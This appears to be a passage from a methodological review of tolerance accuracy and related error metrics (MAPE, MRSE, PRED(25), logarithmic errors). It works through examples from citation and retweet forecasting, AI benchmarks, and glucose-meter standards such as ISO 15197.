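*Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT* (2026) reports the shares of forecasts that miss by more than 10% and by more than 20%, along with MAE, MAPE and RMSE. Each share is one minus the tolerance accuracy at that threshold. A MAPE of 8% could mean that the forecast misses by 8% every day, or that it is perfect on nine days and misses by 80% on the tenth. These cases have very different consequences for staffing the phones. The share of misses above 20% is 0% in the first case and 10% in the second.

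A study of equation discovery shows how much tolerance accuracy can leave out. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using a language model to find the formula behind a set of data. They scored the formulas' predictions on 74 physics equations by tolerance accuracy at τ = 0.1 and by normalised mean squared error (NMSE). NMSE has the same formula as the RSE defined in the first section, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean.

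| Method | Tolerance accuracy, τ = 0.1 | NMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes the formulas, program fits the constants | 0.892 | 0.387 |
| LLM-SR, an existing system | 0.892 | 0.051 |
| DrSR, another existing system | 0.665 | 0.169 |

The top two rows tie on tolerance accuracy, but one has more than seven times the NMSE of the other. The NMSE of 0.387 has a standard deviation of 2.05 across equations, roughly what would result if two or three of the 74 equations had an NMSE of about 10 and the rest were close to zero. A few complete failures would barely lower the tolerance accuracy. DrSR gets far fewer predictions within 10% than the method in the top row but has less than half its NMSE, so the two measures rank these two methods in opposite orders.

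The documentation of *Robust Accuracy-Level Metrics for Predictive Model Evaluation*, an R package by Choir, Agustini and colleagues (2026), includes an example similar to models A and B. The first model has moderate errors on most of ten items. The second is within 4% on nine of them but forecasts 5.1 for the tenth, where the true value is 1. The first model has the lower MAPE (0.23 against 0.42), but only 40% of its forecasts have a relative error below the example's threshold of 11.1%, against 90% for the second.

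### "At most" or "less than"

Authors disagree about whether a forecast is correct when its error equals the threshold. Xie and colleagues count it as correct, while *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* requires an error below its threshold of 1%. The choice rarely matters for continuous quantities, but forecasts of small whole numbers often land exactly on the boundary. If the true value is 10 and τ is 0.1, the forecasts 9, 10 and 11 are correct when the error may equal the threshold, but only 10 is correct when the error must be smaller.

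Ties can also come from how the evaluator sets the threshold. The R package's example uses 11.1%, the moderate model's own median relative error, which comes from its forecast of 8 for a true value of 9. The package counts a forecast as correct only if its error is below the threshold, so this forecast counts as wrong and the model gets 40%. If errors equal to the threshold also counted as correct, it would get 50%. The package's method of computing the median always picks one of the model's actual errors, so using a model's own median as its threshold always produces at least one tie.

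Rounding can determine whether a forecast exactly at the threshold counts as correct, because computers store most decimal fractions as approximations. For a true value of 1, standard double-precision arithmetic gives a relative error of 0.10000000000000009 for a forecast of 1.1 and 0.09999999999999998 for a forecast of 0.9. If the relative error must be at most 0.1, the forecast of 0.9 is correct and the forecast of 1.1 is wrong, although both are off by exactly 10%. For questions that ask for a count, *RSLiveBench-UAV* avoids this by multiplying both sides of the inequality so that they are whole numbers. At a threshold of 5%, an answer $\hat{n}$ for a true count $n$ is correct if $100\,|\hat{n} - n| \le 5n$. If the true count is 20, an answer of 21 gives 100 on both sides and is correct.

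### Relative bands and factor bands

"Within 50%" and "within a factor of 1.5" have the same upper limit but different lower limits. If the true value is 100, forecasts from 50 to 150 are within 50%, while forecasts from 66.7 to 150 are within a factor of 1.5, because 100 divided by 1.5 is about 66.7. The two ranges are nearly the same for small tolerances and differ more as the tolerance grows.

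| τ | Forecasts within τ of a true value of 100 | Forecasts within a factor of 1 + τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 to 101 | 99.01 to 101 |
| 0.1 | 90 to 110 | 90.9 to 110 |
| 0.25 | 75 to 125 | 80 to 125 |
| 0.5 | 50 to 150 | 66.7 to 150 |
| 1 | 0 to 200 | 50 to 200 |

Model B, which forecasts 60 for a true value of 100, scores 1.0 on the five items if the band is "within 50%" and 0 if the band is "within a factor of 1.5". Model A scores 0.8 with either band, so the choice of band determines which model scores higher. With a relative band of τ = 1, a forecast of zero always counts as correct, so a model that forecasts zero for everything gets a perfect score. An evaluator therefore needs a factor band rather than a relative one for loose tolerances such as "the right order of magnitude".

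Limiting the log ratio instead of the relative error gives a factor band. For example, $|\ln(\hat{y}/y)| \le \ln 2$ means that the forecast is within a factor of two of the actual value. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* reports both 1% accuracy and the median symmetric accuracy described in the previous section, the latter under the name "relative error". Adding 1 to the median symmetric accuracy gives the factor within which about half of the forecasts fall.

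### Small true values and zeros

A relative band shrinks with the true value. With τ = 0.1, the band around a true value of 2 extends only 0.2 on each side, so a whole-number forecast counts as accurate only if it is exactly 2. A whole-number forecast can be off by 1 and still count as accurate only when the true value is at least $1/\tau$, which is 10 for a tolerance of 10%, 20 for 5% and 100 for 1%.

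A percentage tolerance allows a smaller absolute error when the true count is small. *CellFMCount* (2025) scores automatic cell counts in microscope images partly by the share that are within 5% of the true count, the error that experts in the field accept. If an image has 19 cells, a count of 20 is marked wrong because it is 5.3% too high, but if the image has 20 cells, a count of 21 is marked correct. A program that is never off by more than one cell can therefore score lower on a test set with many sparse images than on one with crowded images.

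Many models output decimals even when the true value is a whole number, so the results also depend on whether the evaluator rounds the forecasts. A forecast of 2.3 for a true value of 2 is 15% off and counts as wrong at τ = 0.1, but it is exactly right after rounding. A forecast of 10.9 for a true value of 10 is 9% off and counts as correct, but after rounding to 11 it is 10% off and correct only if the tolerance includes errors of exactly 10%.

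An absolute band is an alternative for small values. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can analyse data on the activity of genes at different places in a tissue, allows either relative or absolute tolerances. The paper's example accepts a count within 50 of 1,374,915 cells, a relative tolerance of 0.004%. For gene activity expressed as z-scores, which are distances from the mean in standard deviations, the benchmark allows an absolute error of 0.05. A relative band would make no sense there because a z-score of 0 means average, not none.

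An absolute band has the opposite weakness, since it is loose for small values and strict for large ones. *Tree Models Machine Learning to Identify Liquid Metal based Alloy Superconductor* (2025) counts a predicted temperature as correct if it is less than 5 kelvin from the true value. A forecast of 0 would be correct for every true value below 5 kelvin, while a true value of 100 kelvin requires an error under 5%. Evaluators can accept a forecast that satisfies either a relative or an absolute limit, as Fan and colleagues did when they sorted the errors of their factory network into groups.

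For a true value of zero, the outcome depends on how the evaluator writes the condition. The relative error is undefined, but multiplying both sides of $r \le \tau$ by the true value gives

$$|\hat{y}_i - y_i| \le \tau\,|y_i|,$$

which a forecast of exactly zero satisfies and any other forecast fails. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026), which predicts the behaviour of machine parts with a tolerance of 2%, uses this form, and so do Xie and colleagues. Choir and colleagues instead put every item whose true value is zero in the worst of their four accuracy levels, even if the forecast is exactly right.

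Suppose a shop has 100 products, of which 30 sell nothing. A model correctly forecasts zero for those 30 and is within 10% on 35 of the other 70. Its tolerance accuracy is 65% if exact forecasts of zero count as correct, 35% if all true zeros count as wrong, and 50% if the evaluator excludes them. For measures whose denominators can be zero, *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug sales forecasting system, sensibly requires reporting the undefined cases and which part of the data they affect, instead of silently substituting a constant.

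Some answers consist of several numbers. *SpatialBench* counts such an answer as correct only if every number is within its tolerance, while *RSLiveBench-UAV* averages the scores for a vehicle's length and width. At a single threshold, a model that always gets exactly one of two numbers within tolerance would score 0 under the stricter rule and 0.5 under averaging.

### PRED(25) and the dispute over MMRE

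Software engineers have long used tolerance accuracy under the name PRED(25), the share of predictions within 25% of the actual value. They developed it mainly for estimates of project effort, usually alongside MMRE, their name for MAPE. It has spread to other predictions about software. *Network Load Analysis and Provisioning of MapReduce Applications* (2012) uses it, along with MAPE, RMSE and R², to score predictions of the network traffic that large data-processing jobs will cause. Rizvandi (2013) uses the same four measures in *Performance Provisioning and Energy Efficiency in Cloud and Distributed Computing Systems*. The 2012 paper defines PRED(25) in words as the share "within 25%" but in its formula as the share with an error "less than 25%", so a prediction that is off by exactly 25% counts as accurate only under the definition in words.

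MMRE became controversial after Foss and three co-authors concluded from simulations in 2003 that it does not reliably select the better of two estimation models. This is largely because MMRE rewards low forecasts. In the lognormal example with σ = 1, MMRE is lower for a model that always forecasts 36.8 than for one that always forecasts the median, 100. A project planner who used MMRE to choose between them would pick the model that leads to overruns.

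PRED(25) ranks these two models in the opposite order from MMRE, and so avoids MMRE's mistake in this example. The forecast of 100 is within 25% of the outcome about 20% of the time, and the forecast of 36.8 about 13% of the time.

However, PRED(25) treats all estimates outside its tolerance as equally wrong. If a project takes 100 person-months, estimates of 74 and 10 count the same, although the lower one would do far more harm to a budget. PRED(25) can also favour a low forecast when outcomes fall into two groups, as in the example of a post that will get either about 11 shares or at least 100. And because it records only whether each forecast is within the tolerance, it needs a lot of data to distinguish between models. On 40 projects, a PRED(25) of 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between the two models above.

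Researchers in this field continued to use relative error despite the criticism of MMRE and the availability of PRED(25). In *Sequential Model Optimization for Software Process Control*, Xia, Shu and colleagues (2019) compared estimation methods on 1,161 traditional projects and 120 from GitHub. They used the magnitude of relative error and "standardized accuracy", a measure by Shepperd and MacDonell that compares a model's mean absolute error with that of random guessing. Standardized accuracy doesn't divide by individual true values, so it doesn't inherently favor low estimates of small projects, but the largest projects influence it most.

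### R-Acc and other measures called accuracy

The closest established label to R-Acc is RAcc, which stands for "relaxed accuracy" in *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025). It is the usual score for ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. A numerical answer is correct if it is within 5% of the truth, and a text answer must match exactly. The formula in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) counts an error of exactly 5% as correct and takes the best match when a question has several acceptable answers.

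Relaxed accuracy covers both numeric and text answers, so it equals tolerance accuracy only if all the answers are numbers. A paper's R-Acc may be a different measure.

ChartQAPro, a related benchmark, makes an exception for years, which must match exactly. Under a 5% tolerance, an answer of 1950 would count as correct when the true answer is 2020, because the error is only 3.5%. Relative error is misleading for years, as it is for temperatures in degrees Celsius, because their zero point is arbitrary.

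*CellFMCount* calls tolerance accuracy "acceptable count percentage", and *Full-scale Cascade Dynamics Prediction with a Local-First Approach* (2015) calls it "0.2-Precision". The latter counts a forecast of a cascade's size as correct if it is within 20% of the true size. In machine learning, though, "precision" normally means the share of items flagged by a classifier that really belong to the category.

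"Accuracy" can also refer to a measure with no threshold. *Accuracy Can Lie* (2025), a study of tuning configurable software, uses MAPE as one of its two accuracy measures, so a lower number means better accuracy. *Incremental Seeded EM Algorithm for Clusterwise Linear Regression* (2025) measures how well a program recovers the known coefficients behind simulated data, and defines ACC as one minus the relative size of the error, with a minimum of zero. The paper uses this measure because it doesn't require an arbitrary threshold.

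The same formula applied to single forecasts would average $\max(0,\, 1 - r_i)$. Model A would score 0.76 and model B 0.60, whereas their tolerance accuracies at τ = 0.1 are 0.8 and 0. An "accuracy of 0.6" could therefore mean that 60% of forecasts are within the tolerance or, as with model B, that every forecast is 40% off.

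## Evidence from predicting retweets and citations

Researchers forecasting a post's shares or a paper's citations have used MRSE, MAPE and tolerance accuracy side by side. These counts cause problems for every measure because most are tiny and a few are enormous. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* describes a Twitter data set in which over 92.8% of tweets have at most 10 retweets and 0.114% have at least 1,000.

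In the upper tail of such data, the number of items with a count of $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. The survey's estimates of $\alpha$ are 1.92 for Twitter, 2.04 for Weibo and 2.79 for papers in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). A distribution with this kind of tail has a finite mean only if $\alpha$ is above 2 and a finite variance only if it is above 3. Real counts can't exceed the number of users or papers, so their averages are finite, but a few very large counts can determine the mean squared error. Small counts inflate MAPE and MRSE, and a 10% tolerance allows almost no error on them.

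Most of these studies leave out the smallest items. They also usually forecast the final total, including the shares or citations that the item already has, which makes relative errors look smaller. Suppose a post has 90 shares and ends up with 100. A forecast of 105 is 5% off the total but 50% off the growth, because it predicts 15 further shares instead of 10. A forecast of no further growth is correct at threshold $\tau$ for every item that already has at least a fraction $1-\tau$ of its final count, and its relative error is always below 1. None of the citation and retweet studies up to 2020 described below uses this forecast as a baseline.

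### Physics papers and a threshold of 0.1

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, treated each new citation as a random event. In their model, known as RPP, the rate of new citations is the product of the paper's attractiveness $\lambda$, an ageing factor that eventually fades, and the number of citations so far plus a constant $m$. A paper with $n$ citations now then has an expected later total of

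$$(m+n)\,e^{\lambda\,\Delta F} - m,$$

where $\Delta F$ is the amount of the ageing curve between now and the later date.

Because $\lambda$ is in the exponent, a moderate error in estimating it can produce a huge forecast. With $m = 30$, the value Shen and colleagues mostly used, a paper with 20 citations and $\lambda\,\Delta F = 0.5$ has a forecast of 52. Doubling $\lambda$ raises the forecast to 106, and tripling it raises it to 194. A second version of the model assumes that the $\lambda$ values of all papers come from a common prior distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical ones.

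The data covered 463,348 papers from 11 APS journals. Shen and colleagues tested the model on three collections of 3,242, 2,017 and 3,732 papers, each with more than 10 citations in its first five years. They observed each paper for ten years and forecast its citation total for up to 20 years after that. They measured accuracy with MAPE and tolerance accuracy at a threshold of 0.1, and called both standard. They compared the model with an autoregression, which extrapolates from past values, and a linear regression on the logarithms of the counts.

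Without the prior, RPP had higher accuracy (the share of papers predicted within 10%) than either baseline but performed only modestly on MAPE. Shen and colleagues attribute this to large errors on a handful of papers. With the prior, the model did best on both measures. Accuracy alone would have given no reason to add a prior, while MAPE alone might have led someone to dismiss a model that worked well on most papers.

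The version with the prior had an average MAPE of 0.078 over the first ten forecast years for papers from the 1960s in *Physical Review*. The error is probably this low partly because the total already includes ten years of citations. For *Reviews of Modern Physics*, the average MAPE rose from 0.075 for papers from the 1950s to 0.120 for those from the 1980s, which Shen and colleagues attribute to an increasingly skewed distribution of citations.

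### Computer science papers and a threshold of 0.3

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and Predicting Citation Count via Recurrent Neural Network*, used the same two measures but with a threshold of 0.3, taken from a 2016 paper by Xiao and seven co-authors. Their model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. They kept the 143,902 of 2.1 million computer science papers (about 7%) that had more than five citations in their first five years. They observed five years of citations and forecast the next five.

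Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Deep Learning Attention Mechanism*, added an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of a paper's history, and trained the model on MAPE. They kept the threshold of 0.3 and the reference to Xiao. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Attention*, republished the results with the same threshold but gave no reference or reason for it.

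| Model | MAPE, year 1 | Accuracy, year 1 | MAPE, year 5 | Accuracy, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 0.219 | 0.819 | 1.376 | 0.370 |
| Support vector regression | 0.195 | 0.814 | 0.362 | 0.493 |
| Linear regression | 0.136 | 0.924 | 0.386 | 0.482 |
| Regression tree | 0.131 | 0.913 | 0.328 | 0.489 |
| LSTM | 0.123 | 0.940 | 0.317 | 0.551 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.121 | 0.960 | 0.255 | 0.643 |

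The attention model is best in every column, so the choice of measure affects only the order of the weaker models. In year 1, RPP has a slightly higher accuracy than support vector regression but a worse MAPE, and linear regression beats the regression tree on accuracy but not on MAPE. The LSTM paper claims the best MAPE in all five years, but in year 4 the regression tree's was slightly lower, at 0.297 against 0.298.

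RPP's MAPE of 1.376 in year 5 is worse than the MAPE of 1 from forecasting zero citations for every paper. Yet 37% of its forecasts were within 30% of the truth. Even if those were all 30% off, the other 63% must have been off by at least about 200% on average. Forecasts that are too low can't be off by more than 100%, so at least some of the 63% were far too high. RPP looks moderately worse than linear regression on accuracy (0.370 against 0.482), but its MAPE is 3.6 times as large.

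This seems to be RPP without the prior. Both 2018 papers acknowledge that the prior avoids the large errors but say it doesn't improve accuracy, and their tables have no row for RPP with the prior. The MAPE column therefore exaggerates how far the new models are ahead of the best earlier one. Shen and colleagues had found that the prior did improve accuracy on physics papers, though with a threshold of 0.1.

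The two papers also calculate their improvements over RPP differently. For year 5, the LSTM paper divides the gain in accuracy by RPP's accuracy and reports 48.92%. The attention paper divides the gain by its own model's accuracy and reports 42.46%, although its model is more accurate than the LSTM. Dividing by RPP's accuracy in both cases gives 49% and 74%.

Bai, Zhang and Lee (2020), in *Predicting the Citations of Scholarly Paper*, also used the APS data, with 183,336 papers from 1978 to 1998. They compared a random-event model similar to RPP with an ensemble of decision trees that used features such as early citations and the authors' records. The random-event model had the lowest MAE, and the trees had the best MAPE and tolerance accuracy. Bai and colleagues give the formula for accuracy but not the threshold, so readers can't tell how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate.

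Bai and colleagues' results for squared error are inconsistent. In the later forecast years the trees had a lower RMSE, but the random-event model had a much lower "range-normalised" RMSE, about 0.006 against 0.018 in the tenth year. This measure divides the RMSE by the difference between the largest and smallest true values, which is the same for every model on a given test set, so the division can't change the ranking. Bai and colleagues probably scored the models on different sets of papers, which makes their other comparisons less reliable too.

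### Retweets and infinite forecasts

*SEISMIC* (2015), which introduced the retweet model of that name, reports percentiles of the absolute percentage error instead of its mean. After an hour of observation, the error was below 15% for half of the tweets, below 30% for three-quarters and below 62% for 95%. These are tolerance accuracies of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95 at thresholds of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.62. They do not show how large the errors were for the worst 5% of forecasts, which could be slightly above 62% or infinite.

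SEISMIC estimates how many further retweets each retweet will cause. If the estimate is one or more, its forecast of the total is infinite.

Guo and Shakarian (2016), in *A Comparison of Methods for Cascade Prediction*, tested SEISMIC, RPP and several other methods on 14,607 Twitter cascades and 99,257 Weibo cascades. They used only cascades with at least 50 users and made each forecast after the 50th user joined. On Twitter, one of the simplest methods, a regression on how central the original poster was in the network, had a higher average percentage error than SEISMIC, about the same RMSE, and a lower error on the logarithmic scale. On Weibo, RPP was best at identifying the largest 10% of cascades, although methods that used many features of each cascade had lower errors. Guo and Shakarian recommend reporting more than one type of error.

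Cao and colleagues used four accuracy measures in their 2019 study of Weibo. Their model, CoupledGNN, uses two linked neural networks to simulate how a post spreads through the follower network. They trained it on mean relative squared error (MRSE), which they call "robust to outliers". It is robust to posts with huge retweet counts, which would dominate an ordinary squared error, but not to forecasts that are several times too high.

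The Weibo data contained 3,228 cascades with at least five users. The baselines were SEISMIC, a linear regression on hand-picked features, and DeepCas, an earlier neural network. The table gives the results after one hour of observation. The last column gives the share of forecasts that were at least 50% off.

| Model | MRSE | Median squared relative error | MAPE | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
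| SEISMIC | – | 0.2112 | – | 48.63% |
| Feature-based regression | 0.2106 | 0.1254 | 0.3749 | 35.17% |
| DeepCas | 0.2077 | 0.0930 | 0.3633 | 30.00% |
| CoupledGNN | 0.1816 | 0.0946 | 0.3515 | 25.68% |

A reader who saw only the MRSE column would learn nothing about SEISMIC and think that DeepCas was hardly better than the regression. MAPE gives a similar impression because all three models score between 35% and 37%.

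In the median column, DeepCas looks clearly better than the regression and marginally better than CoupledGNN. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 46% for SEISMIC, 35% for the regression, 31% for CoupledGNN, and 30% for DeepCas. SEISMIC is the worst of the four here, but it does not look unusually bad.

In the last column CoupledGNN has a clear lead, and SEISMIC is wrong about half the time. The test set seems to have about 290 posts, since 25.68% is 75 out of 292 and 30.00% is 87 out of 290, so CoupledGNN's lead over DeepCas is about 12 posts. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so some of the 4.3-point gap could be chance. CoupledGNN also led by 2.7 points after two hours and 4.2 points after three.

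The table has dashes for SEISMIC's MRSE and MAPE because SEISMIC forecast infinite popularity for at least one post. There could be one such forecast or as many as 142, the number of forecasts SEISMIC got wrong. A column with the number of infinite forecasts would have made this clear. Cao and colleagues also tuned SEISMIC to minimise its median error on separate data, which does not penalise a few infinite forecasts.

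Two methods can have similar median errors even when one makes large errors more often. After three hours, SEISMIC and the regression had nearly the same median squared relative error, 0.0823 and 0.0804, so each was typically off by a little over 28%. But 27.15% of SEISMIC's forecasts were off by at least 50%, compared with 18.97% of the regression's, and some of SEISMIC's forecasts were infinite.

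Cao and colleagues also ran the models on simulated cascades in an artificial network. SEISMIC again had no averages. Its median squared relative error was 0.2025, and 47.92% of its forecasts were wrong, compared with 15% to 17% for the other three models.

SEISMIC's typical error after an hour was 15% in the original study and 46% on Weibo. Its average percentage error was 29% after two hours in Chen and Tan's study and 139% after six hours in the GammaCas study. The studies differ in their platforms, cut-offs and tuning, so a model's percentage error in one is a poor guide to its error in another.

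### Small cascades during the pandemic

*From #Jobsearch to #Mask* reuses CoupledGNN's training loss, its 0.5 threshold and three of its four measures, leaving out the median. The study covers tweets about COVID-19 by users in and around Luxembourg between January and July 2020. It adds the text of users' earlier posts to CoupledGNN, on the theory that people who have seen tweets about job losses or school closures are more likely to pass on advice about masks. The extended model, SE-CGNN, did better than all the other models on all three measures.

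The cascades were much smaller than in most of the earlier studies. The study removed those with fewer than three users, 82% of the total, and the remaining 10,579 averaged only 4.78 users. With counts this small, a simple baseline would have been hard to beat. A forecast of 4 for every cascade is less than 50% off for sizes from 3 to 7, and at most 36% of the cascades can have 8 or more users, given the minimum of 3 and the average of 4.78.

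The same two facts also limit the MRSE of this forecast to 0.18. The MRSE is highest when about 80% of cascades have 3 users and 20% have 12. The table compares these limits with the study's results for all COVID-19 tweets.

| Forecast | MRSE | MAPE | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEISMIC | 0.56 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Feature-based regression | 0.36 | 0.40 | 41% |
| DeepCas | 0.28 | 0.40 | 38% |
| CoupledGNN | 0.27 | 0.39 | 35% |
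| SE-CGNN | 0.22 | 0.34 | 31% |
| Always 4 | at most 0.18 | at most 0.41 | at most 36% |

Always forecasting 4 would have beaten every model on MRSE, provided that the test cascades were similar to the whole set. It would probably have beaten them on the other two measures too, because the limits are calculated for the least favourable mix of sizes. Cascade sizes are usually skewed, with many threes and fours and a few large cascades that raise the average. The study's comparison between models may still be sound, since SE-CGNN beat CoupledGNN under the same conditions, but it doesn't show that any of them can predict which tweets will spread.

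The table also has finite averages for SEISMIC, unlike the Weibo study. Either SEISMIC made no infinite forecasts on these data or the researchers excluded them.

The study's text gives SE-CGNN's largest improvement, on tweets about preventive measures, as 23% in the share of wrong forecasts. But that share fell by 18%, from 34.44% to 28.13%. The 23% improvement was in the MAPE, which fell from 0.392 to 0.300.

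### The move to logarithmic errors

MRSE was never a common measure in this field, and the survey's table of measures has no row for it. The table lists 12 papers under tolerance accuracy, 30 under MAPE, 25 under mean squared error and another 11 only under RMSE. It marks 20 of the 25 papers under mean squared error as using logarithms or a similar transformation of the counts, but only two of the 30 under MAPE. The survey explains that logarithms keep extreme values from dominating the loss and make the calculations more stable. It also warns that the choice of measure is often subjective and that a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

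Recent papers have mostly used logarithms too. They often forecast growth after the observation period instead of the final total. Growth can be zero, which makes the relative error undefined, but the MSLE still works.

*Modeling Trend Dynamics with Variational Neural ODEs for Information Popularity Prediction* (2026) uses the MSLE and a "MAPE" of logarithms, which isn't comparable with the MAPE in the citation studies. Its model, VNOIP, improved on the second-best model by 2.9% on the MSLE and 3.8% on this "MAPE" for Twitter data with one day of observation. On APS papers with five years of observation, VNOIP had a slightly better MSLE than a model called CasDo but a worse "MAPE".

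*Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (2026) also uses MSLE and MAPE, and justifies them only by their use in prior work. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (2026) trains its models on the squared error of $\log(1 + \text{count})$. It evaluates them with that error, along with R² and a rank correlation, all on the logarithmic scale. None of these three papers lists MRSE or tolerance accuracy among its measures.

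Logarithmic errors haven't made results easy to compare across papers. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) reports an MSLE of 1.30 on Twitter for CasFlow, a neural network from earlier work, whereas the ConCat paper reports 4.78. Using base 2 instead of natural logarithms can account for a factor of only 2.08, so the rest must come from differences in the data, the observation period or the split between training and test sets. Changing the split alone moved DeepHawkes, another neural network, from third place to sixth out of seven on Twitter.

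In the same paper's Twitter results, the best MSLE for a split by time is 1.17. The typical error is then a factor of about 2.1 if the logarithms are base 2, or 2.9 if they are natural. If the errors followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, only about 7% to 11% of forecasts would be within 10% of the truth, and 23% to 32% would be within 30%. Most of this model's forecasts would therefore count as wrong under the thresholds from the citation studies.

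*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) used the mean absolute log error to fit a model of how often each user retweets each politician or news outlet, so that the few most active pairs would not dominate the fit. Over 55 monthly transitions on Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022, the model had a lower error than a baseline that repeats the previous month's retweets every time except in March 2020, when the COVID-19 outbreak in Italy disrupted people's habits.

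## How the threshold is chosen

An evaluator has to pick a threshold before calculating tolerance accuracy, and the choice can decide which model scores higher, as it does for models A and B. The retweet and citation studies used 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, usually without giving a reason. Thresholds in other fields range from 1% to a factor of two, with reasons given in some fields.

Recent AI work mostly uses thresholds of 10% or less. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* uses a 1% margin for probes, which are simple linear models that estimate the size of a number from a language model's internal activations. A high share of estimates within 1% would suggest that the language model encodes numbers precisely. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* uses a 2% tolerance for nine measurements of an angle grinder, including temperatures,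 motor current and the play in its bearings, but not for fatigue life.

Kochnev, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *NNGPT*, trained a language model to predict a computer-vision network's final accuracy from its code and its accuracy after the first two rounds of training. They report the share of predictions within 5% and within 10%. The 5% tolerance could mean 5% of the true accuracy or 5 percentage points. For a network that ends up 40% accurate, predictions from 38% to 42% would count as correct in the first case, and predictions from 35% to 45% in the second. Xie and colleagues took their 10% tolerance for equation discovery from the paper that introduced DrSR, one of the systems they tested.

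Thresholds vary by field. ChartQA (Masry et al.) adopted its 5% margin from an earlier chart benchmark, PlotQA, to allow for small errors in extracting data from charts automatically. Kidney specialists judge formulas that estimate kidney function from a blood test by the share of estimates within 30% of a direct measurement. Air-quality modellers count the predicted concentrations within a factor of two of the observed ones. Depth estimation, which predicts how far away each point in a photograph is, usually uses a factor of 1.25.

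| Field | Counts as correct | Required share | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers from a language model's activations | within 1% | none | shows how precise the encoding is |
| Behaviour of an angle grinder | within 2% | none | for comparing models, not a failure limit |
| Final accuracy of a neural network | within 5%, within 10% | none | none stated with the results |
| Questions about charts | within 5% | none | errors in automatic data extraction |
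| Equation discovery | within 10% | none | follows an earlier paper |
| Depth from a photograph | within a factor of 1.25 | none | follows earlier papers |
| Home glucose meters | within 15 mg/dL below 100 mg/dL, within 15% from 100 mg/dL | 95% | medical needs of patients |
| Kidney function | within 30% | about 75% adequate, 90% the goal | good enough for clinical decisions |
| Air quality | within a factor of two | 50% | few outliers can't distort it; good models achieve it |

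Unlike the AI conventions, the medical and air-quality conventions include a pass mark, so someone has to decide what score is good enough. Without a pass mark, the score can only be used to rank models, and a reader who learns that 90% of predictions are within 10% still doesn't know whether that is adequate for any purpose.

### Combining an absolute and a relative tolerance

A relative tolerance becomes very strict when the true value is small. The standard for home glucose meters, ISO 15197, therefore uses an absolute tolerance for low values and a relative one for the rest. Under the 2013 edition, testers take blood samples from at least 100 people and measure each sample twice with the meter, using test strips from each of three production batches. The true value comes from a laboratory method.

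A reading is correct if it is within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory value below 100 mg/dL, or within 15% of a laboratory value of 100 mg/dL or more. At least 95% of the readings from each batch must be correct, which is 190 out of 200. The standard also sets quotas for different parts of the glucose range, so a manufacturer can't pass by testing mostly samples in the middle.

| True glucose (mg/dL) | Readings that ISO 15197 accepts | Tolerance as a share of the true value | Readings within 15% |
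|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 to 65 | 30% | 42.5 to 57.5 |
| 70 | 55 to 85 | 21% | 59.5 to 80.5 |
| 100 | 85 to 115 | 15% | 85 to 115 |
| 200 | 170 to 230 | 15% | 170 to 230 |
| 400 | 340 to 460 | 15% | 340 to 460 |

The two rules meet at 100 mg/dL, where 15% is exactly 15 mg/dL. Together they amount to a single condition,

$$|\hat{y} - y| \le \max(a,\ \tau |y|),$$

with $a = 15$ mg/dL and $\tau = 0.15$. The cut-off is at $a/\tau$. This is the same as requiring a relative error of at most $\tau$ after putting a floor of $a/\tau$ in the denominator, as Fan and colleagues did for their factory measurements. A laboratory that reports in mmol/L has to use 0.83 instead of 15.

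The tolerance band jumps at the cut-off unless the absolute and relative tolerances are equal there. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for hospital blood glucose meters sets a tolerance of 12 mg/dL below 75 mg/dL and 12% from 75 mg/dL up, so the allowed error drops from 12 to 9 mg/dL at the cut-off. A reading of 86 is therefore correct if the true value is 74 but wrong if it is 76, although it is closer to 76.

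Standards for glucose meters differ on how to treat small values. The FDA recommends that 95% of home-meter readings fall within 15% of the true value and 99% within 20%, over the whole range, with no absolute allowance. At 50 mg/dL, the 15% limit permits an error of 7.5 mg/dL, half of what ISO 15197 permits. The ISO rule is lenient at low values, where errors may matter most. Doctors usually consider a value below 70 mg/dL to be low blood sugar, but the rule counts a reading of 75 as correct when the true value is 60.

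ISO 15197 partly makes up for this with a second test, which requires at least 99% of readings to fall in the two safest zones of an error grid. The grid is a chart, based on a survey of 100 diabetes specialists, that groups pairs of true and measured values by what would happen if the patient acted on the measured value. An error in the safest zone would not change the treatment, and an error in the next zone would change it with little or no effect on the patient's health.

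*ROAM-Bench* (Ran, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of tolerance. In this robotics benchmark, AI models steer a simulated robot through furnished rooms and answer questions about what is there. An estimated distance is correct if it is within 2 metres or 20% of the reference value, whichever is larger. For floor area, the limits are 5 square metres and 25%. The percentage sets the tolerance for distances above 10 metres and areas above 20 square metres. If the reference distance is 2 metres, any answer from 0 to 4 metres is correct. The width of a gap between two pieces of furniture has a fixed tolerance of 10 centimetres.

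On the five items, a tolerance of 10 units or 20%, whichever is larger, gives A a perfect score, because its miss of 6 on the smallest item is now within the tolerance. B scores 0.4, the same as with a fixed tolerance of 10 units.

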